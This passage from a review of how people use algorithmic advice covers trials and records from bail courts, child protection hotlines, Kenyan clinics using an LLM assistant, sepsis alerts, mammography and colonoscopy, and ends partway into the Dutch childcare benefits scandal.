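Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, but they could only calculate a range because no hearing left the decision to it. A rough version of the calculation for violent crime starts with the 943 hearings without the score, in which the judge and the recommendation disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge chose a signature bond although the recommendation was cash bail, so the records show what the defendants did. In the other 89, the judge imposed cash bail against the recommendation, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond.

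About 5 percent of all defendants in the data committed a new violent crime. If the same was true of the 195, the judge was right in about 185 of those cases and the algorithm in about ten. Even if the algorithm was right in all of the other 89, it would have been right in only about 99 of the 284 disagreements. The researchers' calculation is more careful, but it also puts the judge ahead on violent crime, mainly because the algorithm recommended unnecessary cash bail. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model, and it was also harsher than the judge.

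This comparison treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The judge still does better for anyone who considers an unnecessary bail decision at least 0.35 times as bad as a release that leads to a violent crime. Many people would consider the violent crime more than three times as bad, and for them the data don't show whether the judge does better.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The score influenced decisions. Among defendants with the second-highest rating for new crime, for example, 45 percent received a signature bond when the score was available and 58 percent when it was not. But 28 percent of defendants in the group with the score committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the other group. The researchers also found no significant change in missed hearings, days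 in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly in this county, and bail seemed to have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even perfect predictions could have prevented few crimes or missed hearings, because the judge's choice made no difference to how the other 95 percent behaved.

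The county expanded use of the score before these findings were available. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the score would be available for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, when the trial's two-year follow-up had just begun.

### Reports of child abuse and neglect

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a more encouraging result from a trial in child protection. The trial took place in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to discuss new reports of abuse or neglect. The teams have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each family, and investigate about 30 percent. For a random half of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child.

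The score predicts whether the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years. It is based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and does not take the new allegation into account. A child with a long history can therefore have a high score even if the latest report is trivial, and a child with no history can have a low score despite a clear report of sexual abuse. The workers learned this in training. They recorded looking at the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

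The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills measured harm through hospital records, which are independent of child protection staff and their decisions. Children in the group with the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though the difference was not quite significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068). An index that combined injuries with five other types of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group (p = 0.046).

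These results are promising but fragile. The researchers had specified the six types of visit in advance, but not the index that combined them, and the index only just reached significance. All six types became less common, but none of the reductions was significant on its own. In an earlier abstract, Grimon and Mills put the fall in injury admissions at 29 percent. The trial also found no clear change in later reports to child protection or in foster care placements, although it was too small to detect moderate changes in placements.

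The tool was temporarily unavailable for 11 percent of the children who should have had a score. Their later outcomes were similar to those of the control group, as one would expect if the benefit came from seeing the score, so this accidental comparison supports the main finding.

The teams investigated no more families overall, and no more children with high scores, but they seem to have chosen better within each level of risk. Children whose families they decided not to investigate had less harm afterwards than the corresponding children in the control group. When the teams did investigate, they found injuries more often. Their notes also referred slightly more often to siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider the new allegation.

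That fits the theory that advice helps most when it adds to what people already know. The workers had access to almost all of the records the algorithm used, but the score gave them a quick summary. They also knew about the allegation, which was not among the algorithm's inputs. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty. In simulations, the teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this depends on further assumptions because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided.

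A second trial, reported by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, reached a similar conclusion. It covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a risk score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Unlike in the Colorado trial, high scores led to more intervention. Children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services or go into foster care, while little changed for the others. Reports of maltreatment fell afterwards, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had grown.

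However, fewer reports are weaker evidence than fewer injuries. Reports depend on whether a teacher or neighbour notices a problem and calls, and a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people had reported.

### Why the results differ

| Setting | Who used the advice | What the system provided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening in Sweden | Radiologists | Scores, marks and a rule for the number of readers | More cancers found, less reading, interval cancer rate non-inferior |
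| Clinics in Kenya | Clinical officers | Written suggestions with a warning light | Better notes, no clear change in treatment failure |
| Bail in Wisconsin | A judge | Risk scores and a recommendation | Slightly different decisions, no change in outcomes |
| Child protection in Colorado | Teams of social workers | A score based on family history | Less harm in hospital records, borderline significance |
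| Child protection in Northampton County | Supervisors | A risk score | More help for high-risk children, fewer later reports |

These services differ in too many ways for five trials to show which difference matters most, but the contrast between Sweden and Wisconsin suggests that it matters how strongly the decision affects the outcome. When a radiologist recalls a woman with a tumour, further tests will usually find it, whereas most defendants behave the same whether or not a judge sets cash bail. The Kenyan trial lies somewhere between the two, because a patient's recovery within two weeks depends on much besides the consultation.

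How a tool fits into the workflow seems to matter too. The Swedish software saved work automatically by changing the number of readers, while the Kenyan tool could help only if a busy officer read a suggestion and acted on it. A bail judge decides alone, but in Colorado one team member usually looked up the score and read it out, so the whole group discussed the case with the same information.

The users' expertise doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. Clinical officers have less training than specialist radiologists, so they could gain more from a model that can supply medical knowledge they lack, but they may also reasonably hesitate to follow a suggestion when they can't tell whether it is right. Agweyu and colleagues also point out that Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards.

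### What changes with repeated use

All of these results are averages over the months or years of a trial, but the way people use a system may change during that time. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this problem.

They separate several effects that an ordinary trial mixes together. The following invented results are for four groups of radiologists at the end of the same year.

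| Group | Cancers found per 100 |
|---|---|
| Has never had the software | 80 |
| Gets it today for the first time | 88 |
| Has used it all year | 84 |
| Used it all year but loses it today | 77 |

The immediate effect is the gain from using the software for the first time, eight cancers. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, a loss of four. Together they give the overall effect, a gain of four. The skilling effect is the difference between radiologists who have just lost the software and those who never had it, a loss of three, which would be a sign of deskilling.

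If a trial reported only the overall gain of four, readers would not learn that the software had once been twice as useful. A hospital that knew this could look for the cause. Radiologists may have started to accept wrong marks without checking, or grown tired of false alarms and begun to ignore correct marks. Either would reduce the benefit, so the hospital would need interviews or records of individual decisions to tell which had happened. If a system instead does harm at first and helps later, staff probably need practice before they use it on real cases.

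Randomising individual cases can give a misleading result when behaviour changes in this way. If a doctor has the software for half of her patients, she gets only half the exposure she would get from using it for all of them. Her other patients are also a poor comparison group. If she learns from the software, she treats them better too, and the trial underestimates the benefit. If she loses skill, she treats them worse, and the trial overestimates it.

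In the Dane County trial, the same judge decided cases both with and without the score. Wang and Baiocchi note that a test for carry-over between cases found none, but may have been too weak to detect it. In Colorado, the same pool of workers handled both groups of families. Grimon and Mills found similar reductions in harm across the first three quarters of children to enter the trial, which suggests that workers didn't change much, though the estimates were imprecise. They found no reduction among the last quarter, possibly because they had little time to follow those children. The Kenyan officers stayed in one group throughout, so the comparison was cleaner. But the trial enrolled patients for only 12 weeks, and it didn't test how officers who were used to the tool would do without it.

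Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that could measure all of these effects. Some users always have the system, some never have it, some gain it at different times, and some lose it at different times. At any point, researchers can compare new users, long-term users, former users and people who have never used the system.

This design has smaller groups than a simple trial with the same number of users, so it estimates the overall effect less precisely. It also needs many decision-makers, so a court with a single judge could not use it. A hospital network that introduces software one department at a time could carry out part of the design at little extra cost. Removing the software again would be harder, since staff may object and patients could be worse off if it was helping.

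## Records of systems in use: overrides, alerts and loss of skill

A trial ends after a few months or years, but a court or hospital that keeps using a system builds up a record of every case. The record usually contains the advice, the decision and the time of each, and can cover tens of thousands of cases. Because most of the staff were doing their ordinary work rather than taking part in a study, records can show how often people override advice in practice, who does so most, and whether habits change over the years.

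Records of a system in use don't show what would have happened in the same case without it. If a doctor prescribed the drug that the software suggested, she might have prescribed it anyway. Records also rarely include the reason for a decision, and they often lack the outcome because it can be observed only after certain decisions, a problem called selective labels. To work around these gaps, researchers need either strong assumptions or a natural experiment, such as a court that assigns cases to judges almost at random.

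### When judges override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. Before each hearing, the judge read a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, the facts behind them, and an automatic recommendation to release or detain the defendant. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges had usually decided before the hearing began, so the report contained most of what they knew about the case.

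| Recommendation | Share of cases | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 12% |
| Detain | 16% | 54% |
| All cases | 100% | 18% |

The judges took the algorithm's recommendations into account. At the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points. But the judges still released more than half of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining.

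A judge can have two reasons to override. She may disagree about which defendants are riskier, or she may agree about that and simply want to release more or fewer people than the designers intended. Only the first reason tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they calculated

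difference = misconduct rate among the judge's 80 − misconduct rate among the 80 with the lowest scores.

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A positive difference means the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have.

The second rate is hard to measure because the judge jailed some of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. The researchers estimated it from the decisions of the other judges, who saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. For each score cutoff, they plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the trend line to the point where a judge would release everyone below the cutoff.

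By this measure, about 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct among the people they released was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69 percent estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all.

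Angelova and colleagues also point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate from 15.9 to 14.7 percent of released defendants. Total misconduct would still have risen, because more people would have been released. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, so about 13 of every 100 defendants were released and then misbehaved, compared with about 15 if everyone had been released.

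The results depend heavily on the trend lines. Without using the near-random assignment of cases, the researchers could only have said that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. In a more cautious version, they extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumptions least favourable to the algorithm beyond that point. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse. The findings were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so they probably do not reflect different views about which offences matter most.

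### What set the better judges apart

About 10 percent of the judges did better than the algorithm. This was not just luck, because each judge's results in the first half of the period correlated with their results in the second half, at 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

The better judges overrode at similar rates to the other judges, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, gender, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was among the better ones. The only background that did was police work, which made a judge about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

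The main difference seems to be how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from the same facts the algorithm used. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the extra information must have helped them. The other judges did worse than the model of their decisions, which suggests that whatever they added was mostly noise.

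Some of that noise was visible in the records. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is only weakly related to risk, and too little to aggravating factors noted by court staff, which are more strongly related to it. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points over the next few work periods, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the American economics research organisation that published the working paper. Better judges showed no such pattern.

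In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting cash bail, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay. These differences are only suggestive, because individual results were too noisy to identify the top 10 percent reliably. The researchers instead compared a broader group of judges who had a reasonable chance of being better with judges who almost certainly were not.

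The study supports both sides of the argument about broken-leg cases. Some judges knew things that made their overrides worthwhile, but most of those who acted as if they did were wrong. Banning overrides would lose the good ones, but to keep only those, a court would first have to measure each judge's results over hundreds of cases. The result may not hold for other algorithms, since the judge in the Dane County trial seems to have done better than the recommendations on violent crime.

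### Sentencing in Virginia

Bail judges in that city had one legal aim, to limit misconduct, but judges who sentence people have several, so they may override a recommendation for reasons unrelated to prediction. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a risk score that Virginia introduced in the early 2000s for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. A score below a cutoff led to a recommendation of probation or another alternative to jail and prison.

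Judges followed that recommendation in only 44 percent of cases, but people just below the cutoff were still 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Overall, though, the share of nonviolent offenders who were locked up did not change. Judges seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation as a sign of danger and become harsher towards people above the cutoff, which cancelled out the leniency towards people below it.

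The reshuffling also did not clearly reduce crime. The main estimate was a small increase in reconvictions, about one percentage point within three years, and most other estimates showed no significant change.

Age explains part of this. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison as an adult added nine. Judges have traditionally been lenient towards young offenders because they consider young people less responsible for their actions. At the same score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare people under 23 from jail or prison than they were to spare older people. In a simulation in which judges followed the tool completely, the chance of being locked up rose by 15 percentage points for young people relative to older ones. The actual increase after the tool was introduced was 4 percentage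 points.

These overrides are an example of the omitted payoffs problem, because they reflect the judges' other aims and need not involve a wrong prediction. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies, including the simulations of New York bail decisions described above, overestimated how often judges misjudge risk. That criticism is stronger for sentencing than for bail, because the law allows fewer aims in bail decisions, although reluctance to jail teenagers may influence those too.

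The tool's influence on judges also appeared to fall over time. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges did not find it useful. Judges do not write down why they gave the score less weight, so this can't be confirmed from the records. They may have learned that the score added little, or the novelty may have worn off. A trial that covered only the first year would have overestimated the long-term effect. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the tool produced no detectable gains in public safety and no fall in incarceration, largely because of how judges used their discretion.

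### Advice as protection from blame

A recommendation also changes how risky a decision is for the person who makes it. If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice and that person commits a serious crime, reporters will ask why, whereas a judge who released someone on the algorithm's recommendation can cite that recommendation in their defense.

This may explain why sentences for rape in Virginia became about 24 percent shorter on average after the state introduced a second risk score, for people convicted of sex offences. The score could only lead to recommendations for longer sentences, but several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made them more comfortable with a lenient sentence because they could cite it as a second opinion.

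Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found similar behaviour at bail hearings. Judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, so Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk information behind it. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright argues that recommendations make some decisions less risky for the judge.

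Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing a competitive re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They soon returned to their previous behaviour, and misconduct hardly changed. Agreement with a system can therefore rise and fall without any change in people's trust in it or in its accuracy.

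### Hotline staff and faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study how people react when a system breaks, which the records above don't show. Hotline staff there decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation, and they see a score that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. Researchers could hardly have introduced such errors deliberately in real child protection cases.

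In the first analysis of the fault, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones staff should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. No one had told them which scores were wrong.

This is much more encouraging than most of the experiments with planted errors. One likely reason is that staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history, so a low score for a family with several earlier investigations would have seemed odd. The fault also affected the calculation of inputs that staff could check for themselves. They might not notice a subtler problem, such as a model that underestimates the risk for a whole type of family. The comparison shows only that staff moved away from the wrong scores,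 not that each of their decisions was right for the child.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan patient records

Patient records can show in more detail what happens to a language model's advice, because they contain the model's text and the notes before and after it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) used such records from the same 16 Kenyan clinics as the trial in the previous section. They studied an earlier version of the tool, from July to September 2024. Clinical officers had to press a button to get advice from GPT-4o, and did so in 47 percent of consultations. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations.

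The doctors found a safety concern in 547 of the officers' first drafts, most often an unsuitable drug or a serious condition that the officer had not considered. The model's advice followed local guidelines in 99 percent of encounters and contained made-up or inaccurate content in 3.4 percent. Some of those errors came from misinterpreting local conventions. For example, the model read "FGC", which the officers used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

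In 115 encounters (7.8 percent), the doctors considered a recommendation from the model potentially harmful. Officers appeared to carry it into their final notes in 67 of these, fully in 25 and partly in 42. In 118 encounters, officers used the model's advice to remove an existing risk from their notes, fully in 67 and partly in 51, although the paper's abstract describes the risk as fully removed in all 118. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

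Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers acted on 58 percent of the harmful advice but only 22 percent of the beneficial advice. This may be because officers usually changed nothing, rather than because they could tell good advice from bad and preferred the bad. They left their notes as they were in 62 percent of encounters, including 362 in which the model had given them helpful guidance about a risk.

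A later check of the 37 most serious harmful recommendations supports this explanation. Many were matters of judgement, and in most the model's advice left something out or endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the officer's draft. An officer who ignores the model will keep such an error and will then appear to have adopted harmful advice, but to remove a risk he must read the advice, accept it and rewrite the notes. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is only weak evidence that officers are more easily persuaded by bad advice than by good advice.

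The review had no control group of consultations without the tool. Officers also chose when to use it and may have used it for their hardest cases. Comparing the notes before and after the advice avoids some of these problems, but an officer may have already thought of a change and not yet typed it. The later trial, in which the tool gave its warnings automatically, was needed to test whether any of this affected patients, and it found no clear effect.

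### Sepsis alerts and alert fatigue

The Kenyan officers asked for advice, but many hospital systems interrupt staff with alerts they didn't request. One of the most common was a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of patient record software. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model before anyone outside the company had published a test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays.

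According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the original version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33 percent and a specificity of 83 percent, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. At these rates, about 180 of every 1,000 hospital stays would set off an alert. About 22 of those patients would have sepsis, and the model would miss another 44 who had it. Epic has since revised the model.

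Staff had worked with the model for years without realising how poor it was. A nurse sees alerts for one patient at a time and, as with any filter, gets no sign when the model misses a case.

False alerts also make people pay less attention to correct ones, which researchers call alert fatigue. This is partly a reasonable response, since someone who has found seven of the last eight alerts to be false has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. Workload can also cause it, when staff have no time to look into each alert and start closing them by habit. A more sensitive system can therefore end up protecting fewer patients, as this invented example shows.

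| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 20 | 60 |
| Patients with sepsis among them | 4 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that staff investigate | 90% | 50% |
| Patients with sepsis whom staff investigate | 3.6 | 2.5 |

At the lower threshold, the model catches one more patient a day, but staff investigate about one fewer. A test of the model alone would favour the lower threshold.

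Alert fatigue is hard to measure from records. A hospital can count how many alerts staff close within seconds, but a quick dismissal may be correct. For example, a doctor who has already started antibiotics for sepsis learns nothing new from a sepsis alert. A high dismissal rate is therefore a reason to examine the alerts, but it doesn't prove that staff have become careless.

Another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), did much better. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed its use at five American hospitals in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*. According to a companion paper by Henry and colleagues (2022), TREWS flagged 82 percent of sepsis cases. Doctors and other senior staff looked into 89 percent of its alerts and confirmed 38 percent of the ones they looked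 into. That is about three times the share of correct alerts in the Epic test, although the two studies defined a correct alert differently.

Among patients with sepsis who had an alert before treatment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alert staff confirmed within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. This comparison does not measure the effect of installing TREWS, because every patient in it had an alert. Staff may also have responded fastest when the signs of sepsis were clear or the ward was quiet, and those patients might have done better anyway. The TREWS records do show that staff will keep responding to alerts if enough of them prove useful.

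### An alert only for disagreements

A system can interrupt people less often by alerting them only when their decision conflicts with its own. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of breast-screening software that did this. The study covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, and two radiologists read each woman's images. The software labelled many mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had classified it as highly suspicious, the software showed a warning with the suspicious area marked and prompted the radiologist to look again.

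This warning, which the researchers call a safety net, appeared 3,959 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times (27 percent), and 204 of the women concerned turned out to have breast cancer. That is about one cancer for every 19 warnings, while screening finds cancer in roughly one in 160 women in this population. Because the warning came after the radiologist had reached a decision, it could not discourage them from looking at the image themselves, but it could have made them more relaxed about images without a warning. Some of the 204 cancers might also have been found without it, since a second radiologist read the same images.

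Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. But radiologists chose whether to open the AI software or the ordinary viewer for each examination, so this was not a randomised trial. If they tended to use AI for suspicious images, the detection rate with AI would have been higher even if the software had not helped. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who read the images and for the software's own assessment of them, which should remove much of this problem. Anything else that influenced the choice, such as how tired a radiologist felt, could still distort the comparison.

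The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised women, unlike Germany's PRAIM study, also found more cancers with AI, and this makes the German result more believable. PRAIM shows that a similar benefit is possible in everyday screening at a dozen sites, among radiologists who could work without the software whenever they liked.

### The ironies of automation

These records show how people work with a system, but not how well they would work without it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this concern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the control rooms of factories and power stations. Designers automate the tasks they can, and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails.

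Bainbridge pointed out that this arrangement makes operators worse at the job it leaves them. People are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong. They also lose skills they do not use, so an operator who has spent months watching may be out of practice when an emergency requires manual control. The emergency will probably be an unusual one, because the automatic system handles the ordinary ones. More reliable systems give operators less practice, so the most reliable ones may need the most spending on training.

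Regular use of decision support could cause deskilling, the loss of unaided ability. A doctor who waits for software to mark suspicious spots, for example, may get less practice in finding them. This loss matters whenever the software is switched off, breaks down or misses something.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the screen during the examination. In two randomised trials described in *Augmentation or erosion*, such software raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in one trial and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent in the other.

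Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies performed without AI software at four Polish centres. They compared the three months before the centres introduced the software with the three months afterwards, when doctors used it for some patients and not for others. All 19 doctors were experienced.

| | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
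|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 30 percent lower. The decline may reflect deskilling, and if so, the deskilling happened quickly.

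The last row gives a reason for doubt, because doctors found fewer adenomas with the software than they had found before without it. If the only change had been that they lost some skill at working alone, we would expect them to have found more, as in the trials. Perhaps the loss of skill was too large for the software to make up for, but it is also possible that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both rates.

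The doctors were also busier in the second period, examining 1,382 patients compared with 795 in the first, and someone who has to hurry is likely to miss more. *Augmentation or erosion* adds that the season or a longer-term trend could have affected the results. Centres that never introduced the software would have helped to rule out these explanations, but the study included none.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of the medical literature up to August 2026, found only this study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI. The review describes the result as an early signal that does not show whether the loss lasts or occurs in other specialties.

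Whether such a loss would matter depends on how often doctors work without the software. Suppose the software lowered the unaided adenoma detection rate from 28 to 22 percent, and doctors reached 34 percent with it. A clinic would then have to use it for half of its patients to match its earlier rate, and for more than half to improve on it. A clinic that used it for every patient would reach 34 percent, but would drop to 22 percent whenever the software was unavailable.

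### What knowledge workers report

Outside medicine, most evidence on deskilling comes from self-reports. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with AI, and said whether they had thought critically about each one and how much effort that took. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. Much of their remaining effort went into checking and adapting the AI's answers.

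Self-reports are good evidence of how work feels, and perhaps of which tasks people no longer bother to check. They can't show that anyone has lost a skill, because the survey did not test what participants could do without AI, either then or before they started using it. They also can't show that confidence in AI makes people think less, because people may trust AI most on easy, routine tasks that never needed much thought. Putting less effort into a task may also be sensible, as with the insurance clerk for whom checking was not worth the time.

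Asking people about their own skills is especially unreliable when the skill is noticing mistakes, because they don't know what they missed. A doctor may miss more adenomas than she did last year, or an analyst more weak arguments, without being aware of it. *Augmentation or erosion* suggests testing doctors regularly without AI, although nobody has yet shown that such tests prevent harm. A workplace that started testing before it introduced a system would at least have a baseline for later results. The Polish centres' baseline covered only three months.

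## Case reports and official inquiries

We need case reports and official inquiries to learn how a particular decision went badly wrong, because records of daily use rarely show this. A parliamentary committee or an accident board can question witnesses and demand internal documents, so it can often establish what the system produced, what the person saw and who could have stepped in.

Case reports and official inquiries can't establish how often people miss an AI system's mistakes. Investigators choose cases that ended badly, not similar ones in which a reviewer caught the mistake. They also know the outcome, which can make the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

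### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax authority's benefits department usually paid in advance and checked later. For years the department wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters because of small paperwork mistakes, and the scandal led Mark Rutte's third cabinet to resign in January 2021, according to DutchNews (2023).

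Software selected some of these families for review. After Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) criticised the risk model behind the selection, a member of parliament asked the government to disclose how it worked. The junior finance minister explained the model in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

From April 2013 to November 2019, the department ran the model every month before paying out childcare and housing benefits. Staff had trained it on thousands of applications that reviewers had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application a score from 0 to 1, using facts such as income, benefit debts and the distance between home and childcare. The average score was 0.05, and over 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2. The department sent reviewers only as many of the highest-scoring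 applications as they had time to check, so the threshold for review depended on staffing.

The reviewers saw neither the score nor the reason an application had been selected. They checked each application against the law and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. The department could wrongly cut the allowance if the parents didn't send the documents or if it failed to record them properly. New applicants waited for their money during the review, sometimes for months.

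*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency's own study, reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and that reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of cases. That percentage doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because a reviewer might cut an allowance over a missing document even though the family was entitled to it. Reviewers' decisions also became new training examples, so a wrong cut could lead the model to rate similar families as risky. The department added some randomly chosen applications to the training data, which would have limited this problem.

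#### Nationality in the model

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Not having it raised the score, and people with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found the use of nationality unnecessary and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the department's handling of such data, in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

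The department removed the citizenship input from the childcare model in October 2018, by which time that input predicted little. But another input, the age of a person's citizen service number, indicated how long that person had been in the country and so was also linked to nationality. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) reports that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected. This is partly because the largest allowances go to families with low incomes.

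The pattern showed only when someone compared everyone the model selected with everyone who received the benefit, so a reviewer looking at one file could not have noticed it. The junior minister acknowledged in 2021 that the department had not properly examined the results as a whole until late 2019. Its earlier evaluations covered how the model worked technically, how staff handled the cases and how much money the reviews brought in.

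Human prejudice also played a part. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports on a separate fraud blacklist and an internal investigation that found managers had told staff to use people's nationality and appearance when judging fraud risk.

#### How a small mistake became a large debt

The model determined whom the department checked, but a separate decision set how much parents had to repay after a mistake. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the House of Representatives' report of the first parliamentary inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" approach in which the department reclaimed the entire year's allowance if a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay part of their own contribution.

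Under "all or nothing", a parent who received €9,000 and failed to pay €200 of their own contribution, for example, had to repay the full €9,000, which had already gone to the childcare provider. A proportionate rule would have reclaimed only a small part of the allowance. If officials also suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 equal instalments, in this example €375 a month. Parents who couldn't pay risked losing their car or home.

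The law did not explicitly require this. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised the department that it could reduce allowances proportionately and should judge each case on its merits, though he thought the strict approach was arguable. The department chose the strict approach, and the highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019. Parliament had passed the benefits law without a hardship clause that would have let officials make exceptions.

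The department was also under financial pressure. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recouped that amount every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. Parents who objected waited a long time, and the people who handled their objections were not independent of those who had made the original decision.

#### How much was the model to blame?

The benefits agency compared files the model had selected with files staff had checked for another reason, to find out whether selection by the model led to harsher treatment. For childcare, the comparison group was parents who received large allowances.

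| Childcare files, 600 in each group | Selected by the model | Selected for a large allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Department asked for information | 448 | 499 |
| Parents did not reply fully | 221 | 197 |
| Department then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |
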